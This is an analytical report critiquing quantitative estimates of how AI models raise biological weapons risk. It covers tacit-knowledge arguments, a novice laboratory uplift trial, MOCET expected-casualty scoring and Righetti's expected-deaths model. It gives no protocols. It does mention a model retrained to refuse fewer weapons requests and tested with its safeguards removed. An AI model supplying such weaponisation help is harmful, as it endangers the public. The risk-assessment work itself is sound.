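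In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this barrier is weak and that safety assessments relying on it give false reassurance. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also cite conversations with three AI models from 2024, which they say gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They think models can put into words most of what a determined person needs to know.

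Neither kind of evidence settles the question. The extremist is a single case, which Brent and McKelvey chose because he succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up are poorly documented. His work was also chemical, and Aum's experience suggests that chemistry and biology differ in this respect. The conversations show what a model can say, but the sceptics doubt what a novice can do with it. The trial a year later used better models and still found frequent errors in the advice novices received, though the novices may also have asked worse questions than Brent and McKelvey did.

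*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, argues that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in how long they take to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
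| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are a real barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest forms of misuse need only the skills at the top. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the top skills, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering living things. However, most of these people had teachers, which an attacker working in secret would lack.

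The trial is a useful check because its participants had no teachers either. Without AI, 78% of them learned to pipette accurately within eight weeks and 55% learned to keep cells alive, which supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Hong and colleagues say that cell culture went much better than they had expected for a task that supposedly depends on tacit knowledge, but their sample-size calculation had assumed a success rate of 53%, close to the actual 55%. Their assumptions for the other two core tasks were far too high. They had assumed success rates without AI of 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%.

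Both sides can find support in those low rates. Rodriguez and colleagues trace many of the cloning failures to bad plans, which better AI could correct. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed, for reasons other than the plan. They may have lacked manual skill, run out of time, or not known how to diagnose a failure.

How much AI helps a novice depends mainly on whether it can supply the judgement in the lower rows of the table. Some of that judgement could be written down but hasn't been, and a model that could explain from a photograph why an experiment failed would partly replace a mentor. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and those who uploaded more did no better at cell culture. Newer models may be better at diagnosing failed experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces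 100 tasks in interpreting raw results from routine experiments, and reports improvement between two of the company's 2026 models as well as remaining weaknesses. The tasks test the model alone, so they don't measure whether a novice would know what to photograph and when.

On balance, the evidence suggests that tacit knowledge is not one fixed barrier. Learning basic skills delays a novice by weeks, which offers little protection. There is still little evidence that AI can replace experienced judgement, and little about how much of that judgement an attack would require.

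### Why success in a trial is not success in an attack

The trial's participants, their circumstances and their tasks all differed from those of a real attack, so an analyst estimating harm can't use 5% or 6% directly as an attacker's chance of success.

"Novice" meant different things in different studies, and none of the groups matches the general public.

| Source | Who counts, or who took part |
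|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | At most two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience; half studied a biological subject |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 10 people from non-scientific fields and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program |
| OpenAI's High threshold | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| Anthropic's lower threshold | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background |
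| Anthropic's protocol test | Biologists with doctorates, so not novices |

Most participants in the Active Site trial were university students, and those who took a reasoning test at the end scored about 115 on average, compared with a population average of 100. Those who scored higher were more likely to succeed at cell culture. A randomly chosen adult would probably have done worse. But the few people who have seriously pursued biological weapons were not a random sample either. About half of those in Righetti's data appear to have had a scientific or technical degree.

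The volunteers also worked under unusually good conditions. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training, hourly pay, a bonus for finishing and no reason to hide what they were doing. An attacker would have to arrange everything alone and avoid attention. In other ways the trial was harder than real life. The volunteers could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after the eighth week. An attacker could do all three, though asking for help would risk discovery.

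Another difference is that the trial tested the models without their safety classifiers. This is the right way to measure a model's capability, but it overstates the help that a typical user of a protected service would get. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two versions. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. An estimate for the general public should therefore be based on the help available from Fable, plus some allowance for safeguard failures.

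The tasks covered only part of what an attack would involve. The organisers supplied the materials and the laboratory, simplified some of the work, and set the tasks separately, so nobody had to use the product of one in the next. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project by themselves. The trial also stopped at a harmless virus and left out every step between having a pathogen and hurting somebody. Each omitted step lowers the chance of success, and AI may help more or less with some of these steps than with the tasks in the trial.

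### How many people would keep going?

People also give up. In the trial, 84% of participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but the organisers paid them. An attacker working alone for months, with repeated failures and no salary, has more reasons to stop.

Righetti's GovAI report handles this with a simple assumption: about half of people persist through each doubling of the effort required. If 100 people would work on a project for one month, 50 would continue for two months, 25 for four and about 12 for eight. The share who persist is then inversely proportional to the effort:

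**share who persist = starting effort ÷ effort required**

By this rule, if AI halves the work, twice as many people persist to the end. AI could therefore raise the number of successes even if it did not improve the success rate of those who persist. In the trial, the time by which half of the group had succeeded at cell culture fell from 45 days to 31. If AI shortened a whole project in the same proportion, about 45% more people would persist to the end.

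The assumption is convenient, but little evidence supports the exact figure of one half, and the results are sensitive to it when the project is long.

| Months of work required | If a third persist through each doubling | If half persist | If three-quarters persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 11 | 25 | 56 |
| 16 | 1 | 6 | 32 |

For a project of 16 months, the highest and lowest assumptions differ about 25-fold. Halving the work would triple the number of people who persist under the lowest assumption, but raise it by only a third under the highest.

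AI might also affect persistence directly, by encouraging people or by making the work less unpleasant. The trial showed no sign of this, since both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout. The AI group became less confident in its tools, which suggests that bad advice could even make some people give up sooner.

Suppose, with invented figures for the missing parts, that 25% of people who start a project persist, 5% of those can do the laboratory work, and 10% of those manage everything that the trial left out. The chance of success is then 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 800. If AI multiplies the success rate in the laboratory by 1.4 and changes nothing else, the chance rises to about 1 in 570. If it also halves the effort required, so that 50% persist, the chance rises to about 1 in 290, or 2.8 times the original. Most of that increase comes from persistence, which the trial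 was not designed to measure.

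## Can an AI model's answers be scored in expected casualties?

Testing novices in a laboratory is slow. The Active Site trial ran for eight weeks, and companies had released newer models before its results appeared. Scoring a model's written answers by computer is much faster. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes a way to convert such a score into expected casualties, which people can compare with the toll of familiar dangers such as shootings and road accidents.

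### From an answer to a casualty figure

The calculation has five stages:

1. Ask the model for instructions and split its answer into steps.
2. Estimate each step's chance of success from similar text that is already known to be right or wrong.
3. Multiply these chances together to get the chance that every step succeeds.
4. Multiply the result by the average number of casualties in past events with the same weapon. This gives the MOCET score, in expected casualties per attempt.
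5. Multiply by the number of attempts per year to get the Cumulative MOCET score.

**score per attempt = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × average past casualties**

**yearly score = score per attempt × attempts per year**

This is the basic equation from the first section, with the success rate estimated from the text of the answer. An answer with 20 steps, each with an 80% chance of working, has an overall chance of success of 0.8^20, or about 1.2%.

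Kim and Potluri tried the method on a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that a third party had retrained to refuse fewer requests.

| | Sarin | Anthrax |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that every step succeeds | 0.82% | 1.18% |
| Average casualties per past event | 2,315 | 49.6 |
| Expected casualties per attempt | 19 | 0.58 |
| Attempts per year | 30 | 30 |
| Expected casualties per year | 568 | 17.5 |

The sarin score is about 32 times the anthrax score because the average for past sarin events is 47 times the average for past anthrax events. The AI model's anthrax answer got the higher chance of success, which narrows the gap. The two yearly figures cannot be added together, because each assumes that the same 30 attackers all chose that weapon.

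The method's Monte Carlo simulation only draws successes and failures at random, so its average approaches the product of the step probabilities and the casualty figure. The simulation does not show how uncertain those inputs are, and the published scores have no 90% intervals.

Kim and Potluri divide an attack into research, procurement, building and deployment, and they score only the building stage, which they consider the main bottleneck. They then multiply that score by the casualties of completed attacks, which treats procurement and deployment as certain to succeed. If each of those had a 50% chance of success, the scores would fall to a quarter of their value. The scores also have no baseline, so they do not measure marginal risk.

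### Where the step probabilities come from

To estimate a step's chance of success, a program converts the step's text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then finds the 20 closest texts whose outcomes are known and uses the share that were successes as its estimate, so 16 successes would give 80%.

Ideally, those 20 texts would describe steps that people had actually carried out, which is how the paper's appendix describes the method. In practice, the evidence seems to come largely from benchmarks, which are standard sets of exam-style questions. Kim and Potluri checked the method on questions about general knowledge, advanced science and weapons-related topics, and it gave significantly higher probabilities to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

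That result shows that the method does better than chance, but not that steps rated 80% succeed 80% of the time. Similar texts can also differ in a detail that determines whether the instructions work. For example, "bake for 20 minutes" and "bake for 200 minutes" are nearly identical, but the second would ruin a cake. Even a reliable measure of whether text is correct would not measure whether a novice could do what it describes.

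Two "PhD-level" raters also estimated each answer's chance of success. They gave the sarin answer 0.5%, fairly close to the automated estimate of 0.82%, and the anthrax answer 16.5%, about 14 times the automated estimate. Using the raters' estimate raises the anthrax score from 0.58 to 8.2 casualties per attempt, and from 17.5 to about 246 casualties a year.

Kim and Potluri say the comparison indirectly supports their method and also reveals its limits. The sarin result offers some support, but a 14-fold disagreement on one of two answers is a poor result for a method meant to substitute for experts. The raters could be wrong instead, since there were only two and nobody can test their judgement by trying the instructions.

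Another rough check suggests that the automated figures are too high. In the Anthropic test in the previous section, biologists using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of 18 possible fatal errors, avoiding about 76%. Multiplying as MOCET does gives them a chance of 0.76^18, or about 0.7%, of avoiding all 18. By that measure, trained biologists with a leading 2026 model did slightly worse than a small, older model working alone. The tasks and grading differed, but it is hard to believe that both figures are right.

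Grading each step against a list of known requirements might work better than comparing it with similar text. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes an automated grader that does this for common laboratory procedures. In early tests it performed as well as human experts, though RAND wants a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. The grader does not convert its results into casualties.

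### How small errors grow

Kim and Potluri describe their framework as robust because a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the final score by only about 1%, but this holds only for a particular kind of deviation in very short answers.

Their derivation asks what happens if an analyst replaces all the individual probabilities with their average. Some steps are above the average and others below it, so most of the error cancels out. The part that remains is approximately:

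**relative error ≈ ½ × the sum, over all steps, of (deviation ÷ average)²**

A 10% deviation adds ½ × 0.1², or 0.5%, for each step. Two steps give the 1% error that Kim and Potluri report, and 20 steps give 10%, which is still small. The derivation also assumes that the average itself is correct, which is the larger problem.

If the method overestimates every step by 10%, the errors don't cancel out, and over 20 steps the result is 6.7 times too high (1.1^20). The table shows several kinds of error for an answer whose 20 steps have a true average of 80%.

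| Error in the 20 step probabilities | True chance | Estimated chance | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 1.2% | – |
| Half the steps are really 88% and half 72%, but all are estimated at 80% | 1.0% | 1.2% | About 10% too high |
| Each estimate is off by about 10%, independently and at random | 1.2% | Usually 0.6% to 2.4% | Up to twofold either way |
| Every estimate is 10% too high | 1.2% | 7.8% | 6.7 times too high |
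| Every estimate is 10% too low | 1.2% | 0.14% | 8.2 times too low |

Random errors of about this size are unavoidable with only 20 comparison texts per step. If the true share of successes is 80%, the share in a sample of 20 will typically be off by about nine percentage points, or 11% of the true value.

The errors are also likely to run in the same direction, because every estimate comes from the same method and the same kind of data. If exam questions are easier to get right than practical steps, the method will overestimate the chance of success at nearly every step. Small disagreements also multiply across steps. If the anthrax answer had 20 steps, the raters' estimates would only have had to be 14% higher than the program's at each step to produce the 14-fold gap.

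The score also depends on how many steps an answer is split into. At 80% per step, an answer split into 10 steps has an 11% chance of success, and the same answer split into 20 has a 1.2% chance. Splitting a step in two should raise the probability of each half, but nothing in a method based on similar text ensures this. A model that gives fuller instructions could therefore get a lower score than one that leaves steps out.

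The calculation also assumes that the attacker asks the model only once and cannot check its answer, as Kim and Potluri acknowledge. This could make the score much too low. If the attacker could notice each failure and make one independent second attempt at every step, the chance of success per step would rise from 80% to 96%, and the overall chance from 1.2% to 44%. Real second attempts would help less, because someone who misunderstood a step once may well misunderstand it again.

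### Which events are behind the averages?

Kim and Potluri base the sarin figure on five events since 1975 with at least 1,875 deaths and 9,700 injuries, but do not name the events. Aum Shinrikyo's two attacks killed about 20 people, so nearly all of the deaths must come from other events.

The likely source is Syria's civil war. Alhaffar, Zarzar and colleagues (2026), in *Short and long-term health consequences of the 2013 Sarin attack in Ghouta*, put the deaths in that attack at over 1,300 and note that reports differ. *Responding to chemical weapons violations in Syria* counts at least 83 deaths from a government attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Other estimates go up to 1,729 for Ghouta and about 100 for Khan Shaykhun. Adding these higher estimates to the 26 deaths from a third Syrian attack, at Khan al-Assal, and the 7 and 13 from Aum's two attacks gives exactly 1,875 deaths in five events.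 The match may be a coincidence, but no set of events could reach that total without a large attack by a state.

Leaving out the Syrian attacks lowers the published average number of casualties by only 7%, to about 2,160, but lowers the average number of deaths from 375 to fewer than 10. These averages use the figures in *Aum Shinrikyo: once and future threat?* (Olson, 1999), which reports 7 deaths and 500 people taken to hospital in Matsumoto, and 12 deaths and just under 3,800 injuries in Tokyo.

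The definition of an injury matters more than the choice of events. Only about 200 of the Matsumoto patients stayed in hospital overnight, and nearly 1,000 of those injured in Tokyo needed hospital care. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* gives much higher totals, based partly on the 6,226 people who reported an injury to the Tokyo police. The table changes only the harm, keeping the success rate at 0.82% and the number of attempts at 30 a year.

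| Events and harm counted | Average per event | Per attempt | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five events, all casualties (Kim and Potluri) | 2,315 | 19 | 568 |
| Aum's two attacks, highest injury counts | 3,450 | 28 | 850 |
| Aum's two attacks, Olson's injury counts | 2,160 | 18 | 530 |
| Aum's two attacks, dead or hospitalised | 610 | 5 | 150 |
| Five events, deaths only | 375 | 3 | 92 |
| Aum's two attacks, deaths only | 9.5 | 0.08 | 2.3 |

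Most of the injuries in the Tokyo attack were mild. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, counts 54 severe injuries, 980 moderate ones and over 5,000 people who sought medical care. The severe injuries and the 12 deaths together meet California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but they are about 1% of the total that a casualty count would include.

The anthrax average covers six events with at least 81 deaths and 217 injuries. Most of the deaths probably come from the Soviet accident at Sverdlovsk, not from an attack. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites official Soviet figures of 96 cases and 66 deaths, but says the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

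The 2001 letters add 22 casualties, and Olson reports no injuries from Aum's attempt with anthrax. No known attack accounts for the remaining 180 or so of the 298 casualties, so the table may include natural outbreaks. Counting only the letters lowers the anthrax score to 0.26 casualties per attempt, or about 8 a year. One event is a weak basis for an average, and the suspect in that case was an expert.

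The averages for different weapons do not measure the same thing either. For ricin, Kim and Potluri list at least 20 events with 11 casualties in total, so at least nine events harmed nobody. The ricin average already includes these failures, so multiplying it by a chance of success counts them twice. The sarin average seems to include only attacks that caused serious harm.

### Thirty attackers a year

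The yearly scores assume 30 attempts, which Kim and Potluri describe as the number of mass murders in 2017. Their source, the FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States in 2016 and 2017* (2018), instead counts incidents in which someone killed or tried to kill people in a populated area. Only 13 of the 30 incidents in 2017 met the federal definition of a mass killing, which is three or more people killed, and in seven nobody was killed.

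With 13 attempts, the yearly sarin score would drop from 568 to about 246. USAFacts' *How many active shooter incidents occur in the US?* gives 61 incidents for 2021, which would instead raise the score to about 1,155.

Even with a corrected count, the calculation would still have its main problem: it treats every one of these gunmen as if he had chosen a chemical or biological weapon instead. A gun is quick to use and needs little preparation, and many of the shootings began with a grievance against a relative or an employer. The number of shootings is some evidence of how many people are willing to kill strangers, but very little evidence of how many would spend months on a difficult technical project.

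The result also looks too high compared with the historical record. Thirty attempts a year with a 0.82% success rate would mean a sarin attack on the scale of Tokyo about once every four years in the United States alone. The 568 casualties a year are about twice the worldwide average for all chemical events in the database that Tin and colleagues analysed, and still well above it after correcting for the low count for Tokyo. However, the lack of such an attack since Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 is only weak evidence against the score, because the chance of seeing none by now would be about 50% even if the score were right.

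Kim and Potluri also compare their per-attempt score with the FBI's average of 18.86 casualties per shooting, which is almost identical to the sarin score of 18.94. However, the FBI figure is an average over shootings that took place, while the sarin score is an average over attempts, more than 99% of which would harm nobody. The FBI average would also be about 8 without the 2017 Las Vegas attack, which accounts for 547 of the 943 casualties.

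### When would a ranking still hold?

Kim and Potluri accept that the step probabilities and casualty figures need better data, and they ask readers to treat the score as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They also argue that the score is "inherently a monotonic measurement", meaning it rises as the danger rises, so it is reliable for assessing safety measures even if the exact numbers are wrong.

The yearly scores are too uncertain to give even an order-of-magnitude estimate. The score is about one anthrax casualty a year using the automated success rate, the casualties of the 2001 letters and four attempts a year, which is roughly the worldwide rate for all biological weapons in Tin and colleagues' data. It is about 500 using the raters' success rate, the published casualty average and the 61 shootings of 2021 as the number of attempts.

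The argument about rankings is stronger when two models answer the same question about the same weapon. The casualty average and the number of attempts are then the same for both models and cancel out, so uncertainty about them doesn't affect the ranking. If both answers have the same number of steps, an error that affects every step equally cancels out too.

If one answer has 15 steps and the other has 25, overestimating every step by 10% favours the longer one by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. Random errors in the estimates could easily produce a twofold or threefold gap between equally good answers. A 50% gap would therefore not be worth taking seriously, but a tenfold gap between answers of similar length would be, particularly if it recurred when the models answered the same question several times.

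A ranking of different weapons is much less reliable. Using the raters' success rates reduces the ratio of the sarin score to the anthrax score from 32 to 1.4. If the sarin average also includes only the people Aum killed or put in hospital, and the anthrax average only the victims of the letters, anthrax scores higher than sarin.

The score works well for safeguards in the simplest case. A filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests, with no way for users to try again, cuts the score by 90% regardless of the casualty average. The score works less well for a safeguard that makes answers vaguer, because a vague answer may have fewer steps and so get a higher score. Judging whether a safeguard is sufficient still requires the absolute number, which is the least supported part of the method.

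In Kim and Potluri's case study, retraining slightly lowered the model's benchmark results, for example from 71% to 66% on questions about biology relevant to weapons. Its answers still scored above zero, and Kim and Potluri take this as evidence that such models can meaningfully lower the barriers for attackers. This is weak evidence, because multiplying positive probabilities always gives a positive number, even for bad instructions. They report no scores for the original model or for textbook instructions, which would show whether the retrained model added anything.

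The tested model is also small and old, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. It has 8 billion parameters and scored 27% on a set of four-option advanced science questions, where guessing would give 25%. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes leading models as increasingly useful for work that used to require years of training, including solving laboratory problems. SecureBio tracks this with an index that combines several biology benchmarks into one number, and does not express the result in casualties.

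Researchers could test the method without dangerous material. The Active Site trial recorded the advice that novices received on harmless tasks and whether they succeeded. Researchers could score that advice with MOCET and compare the predicted success rates with the actual ones to see whether the step probabilities are too high or too low, and by how much.

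## How are the parts combined into expected deaths per year?

MOCET starts from a chatbot's answer, whereas Righetti's GovAI model starts from how many people could carry out an attack, how many would want to, and how many others would die if one of them succeeded.

The model covers only attacks in which an individual or a group of up to five, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, makes and releases a contagious virus, starting an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose this scenario because epidemics can kill far more people than most other attacks, and because lone attackers are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI could make more difference to them than to a well-funded group.

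### The six factors

**expected deaths per year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalisation × escalation × deaths per epidemic**

- **Actors** are people with a given level of education and enough money to make an attempt.
- **Laboratory success** is the share of them who could produce a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody tried to stop them.
- **Operational success** is the share of those people who would also manage everything outside the experiment itself, such as setting up in secret and avoiding the police.
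- **Radicalisation** is the chance that a person spends at least a month in a given year trying to make such a weapon.
- **Escalation** is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.
- **Deaths per epidemic** is the average toll if it does.

This expands the basic equation from the first section. Actors and radicalisation determine the number of attempts, while laboratory success, operational success and escalation determine how likely an attempt is to cause an epidemic.

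Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("graduates" below), and everyone else.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Everyone else | Evidence, as Righetti rates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
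| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Low |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% | Medium |
| Radicalisation, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Low |
| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

Righetti's summary tables mislabel operational success as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", which is the failure rate. The main text defines the factor as success, and the results fit that definition better. Treating 67% and 26% as success rates gives 124,000 people able to carry out an attack today, which is much closer to Righetti's published 89,000 than the roughly 306,000 they would give as failure rates.

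The figure for graduates also varies within the report. It is 26% in the main tables and 33% in the executive summary, while the text says that Righetti raised it to 50%.

### Where the inputs come from

The number of actors comes mostly from official statistics. About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant doctorate in the United States. Righetti multiplies this by 16 to include earlier years, by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The result is about 87,000, which Righetti raises to 150,000 after comparing it with unpublished estimates. The 90% interval is 40,000 to 400,000.

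Laboratory success is harder to estimate because, when Righetti was writing, no public study had measured how well novices do this kind of work. The Active Site trial described earlier came later and used simpler tasks. Righetti combined three indirect sources:

| Source | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of 12 specialists in a 2024 study | 55–75% | 0–5% |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | 11% | 1% |
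| Error rates in other skilled work, such as surgery | 13% | 0.02% |
| Value that Righetti uses | 20% | 1% |

In the survey in the second row, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts) about several of the quantities in the model. They report the results in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

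The median respondent gave a graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Few people would keep going for a year, but those who did would account for 63% of the successes. Righetti concludes that AI would have to speed novices up a great deal to change the total much, because most would give up within a few months.

Righetti estimates the chance of operational success by comparing several kinds of crime. Individuals who tried to obtain a biological weapon succeeded in about 21% of recorded cases. Of 32 known plots to kill a US president since the Second World War, two (6%) injured their target. Of 23 elaborate heists, 18 (78%) succeeded. These rates differ more than tenfold, and none of the crimes is very similar to a biological attack.

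The parts also overlap, because somebody who has already succeeded at difficult laboratory work is probably more careful and determined than average. The general success rate for criminals would therefore be too low for them. Righetti adjusts for this by judgement. One reviewer objected that a good scientist "may be terrible at operational security", and another could not see how to separate the two kinds of success.

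Escalation is the hardest factor for an outsider to check. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that a known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%. These figures draw heavily on private conversations, and Righetti withholds the details because they could help an attacker. The survey did little to settle the estimate, because respondents were split between those confident that a suitable virus was known and those confident that it was not.

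The death toll of 2.5 million comes from the data on natural epidemics discussed earlier. Righetti gives this evidence a high rating, assuming that a deliberate epidemic would resemble a natural one.

### How many people would try?

Radicalisation is the most uncertain of the six factors. Righetti's 90% interval for each of the two educated groups spans a factor of 100.

Righetti looks for comparable behaviour and asks whether epidemic terrorism would be more or less common.

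| Comparison | Rate per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 0.3 |
| Mass shootings in the United States | 0.08 |
| People with degrees who sought biological weapons | 0.01 |
| Plots to kill a US president, main text | 0.1 |
| Plots to kill a US president, appendix | 0.0025 |

The last two rows describe the same 32 plots. The main text gives "~32 per 400M people-years", or roughly 0.1 per million. The appendix divides the 32 plots by the person-years of about 175 million American adults since the war, and gets one plot per 400 million person-years. The appendix is correct, so the main text's figure is more than 30 times too high.

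This may have affected the risk estimate. The rate Righetti uses for graduates, 0.03, is about halfway between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. If Righetti chose it as a midpoint, correcting the assassination figure would lower the rate to about 0.005. The estimated risk would then be about a sixth as large, if the rates for the other groups fell in proportion.

The appendix also estimates the overall rate another way, by averaging rates based on past violence with rates based on how many people hold extreme beliefs. This gives about one person in a billion making a serious attempt in a given year, or 0.001 per million, which is a thirtieth of the rate in the model.

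The model's rates, applied to everyone in each group, imply about 0.6 attempts a year by graduates, two a year by people without science degrees, and one every 22 years by biology PhDs. But Righetti found only about two people in 30 years who might plausibly have chosen an epidemic weapon. Unrecorded attempts could explain some of the difference, and the reviewers did not think the rates were too high. The median superforecaster's range for graduates was about three times higher than Righetti's.

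People also disagree about whether experts are more likely than others to try. Righetti assumes that a biology PhD is ten times as likely to try as a graduate, because experts know that the option exists and have a better chance of succeeding. Several reviewers thought the opposite, since people with technical degrees tend to have more to lose. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. That is good evidence against a high rate of attempts, but only weak evidence against Righetti's rate of one every 22 years, which would still leave about a one-in-three chance of seeing none in 25 years.

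### Multiplying the factors

For biology PhDs without advanced AI help, the calculation is:

**150,000 × 20% × 67% = 20,100 people able to carry out an attack**

**20,100 × 0.3 per million = 0.6% chance of an attack per year**

Righetti then considers an AI system that crosses two capability thresholds. It crosses the laboratory threshold if, in a randomised trial, it increases by 10 percentage points the share of graduates who complete a difficult virus-production task within three months. It crosses the operational threshold if graduates using it write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier study, plans by teams using only the internet averaged 3.5.

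| | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to attack, baseline | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 124,100 |
| Chance of an attack per year, baseline | 0.60% | 0.16% | 0.05% | 0.81% |
| People able to attack, with AI | 40,200 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1,132,200 |
| Chance of an attack per year, with AI | 1.2% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 5.7% |

One attack in five causes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16% at baseline and 1.1% with AI. Righetti's published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because they come from a Monte Carlo simulation.

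AI changes who the risk comes from as well as how large it is. At baseline, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk, although graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. With AI, graduates account for 60% of the risk.

Besides the 10-point gain for graduates, Righetti assumes that an AI system this capable would double the laboratory success of PhDs and multiply that of people without science degrees by ten. The scenario also doubles the motivation of everyone except PhDs, on the assumption that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. Adding the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes.

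| Change | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Everyone else's rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Motivation doubles for graduates and everyone else | 1.14% |

The gain that the trial would measure accounts for only about a third of the increase in risk. Almost half comes from the doubling of motivation, which is a guess. Without the doubling, the risk would still be about four times the baseline. One reviewer considered raising the motivation figures but decided against it as "too speculative".

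Motivation matters so much in this table because it comes last, when the number of capable people who could be motivated is already much larger. If AI doubled motivation but left everyone's abilities unchanged, the risk would rise by only 0.04 percentage points.

Crossing the operational threshold does not change the model's numbers. Righetti keeps the chance of operational success the same, arguing that two effects roughly cancel out. AI would help people with planning, but those who could succeed in the laboratory only with AI's help would be less capable on average than those who could succeed without it. This is reasonable, but it means the model cannot be used to estimate how much risk an AI system would add by helping with planning alone.

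It could also be hard to tell whether an AI system has crossed the laboratory threshold. The trial that Righetti describes has 100 participants. If half of them had AI, and the true success rates were 1% without it and 11% with it, a typical result would be no successes in the group without AI and five in the group with it. The P value would be 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. A company could therefore report no clear uplift from a system that had crossed the threshold.

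### Why the median is not the expected toll

At baseline, a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti's published figure is 2,000. With AI, the chance rises to 1.05%, which gives about 26,000 expected deaths a year, but the published figure is 14,000.

The main reason is that the published results are medians, while 2.5 million is an average. Righetti's 90% interval for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. A log-normal curve with that interval has a median of 1 million and an average of about 2.7 million. Dividing the published 2,000 deaths by 0.15% gives about 1.3 million per epidemic, which is much closer to the median than to the average.

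In the summary, Righetti calls the increase of 12,000 "additional expected deaths per year". But Righetti refers to the baseline of about 2,000 as the median when discussing how sensitive the model is. Expected deaths are an average, which can be several times higher than the median, as in the invented example in the first section.

Righetti does not publish the averages, but we can estimate them from the 90% intervals. The baseline interval is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. If the results follow a log-normal curve, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is the median, and the width of the interval gives the spread (a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide):

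**median = √(146 × 35,000) = about 2,260**

**spread = ln(35,000 ÷ 146) ÷ 3.29 = 1.67**

**average = 2,260 × e^(1.67² ÷ 2) = about 9,000**

The same method gives the other averages in the table.

| Result | Central values multiplied | Published by Righetti | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, baseline | 0.16% | 0.15% | 0.39% |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, with AI | 1.1% | 1.05% | 3.4% |
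| Deaths per year, baseline | 4,100 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Deaths per year, with AI | 28,000 | 14,000 | 79,000 |

By this estimate, AI adds about 70,000 expected deaths a year, nearly six times the published estimate of 12,000. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per death, the yearly harm is about $600 billion, compared with about $100 billion under the published estimate. The $600 billion figure would clearly reach the "hundreds of billions of dollars" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, if that definition applied to yearly averages.

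The averages are rough, because about half of each comes from the highest 5% of the curve, which the published interval doesn't describe. The real simulation might have a thinner tail, but even if no simulated value were above 35,000, the baseline average on this curve would be about 6,000, three times the published figure. Multiplying the average chance of an epidemic by the average toll gives similar results, about 9,600 deaths a year at baseline and 86,000 with AI.

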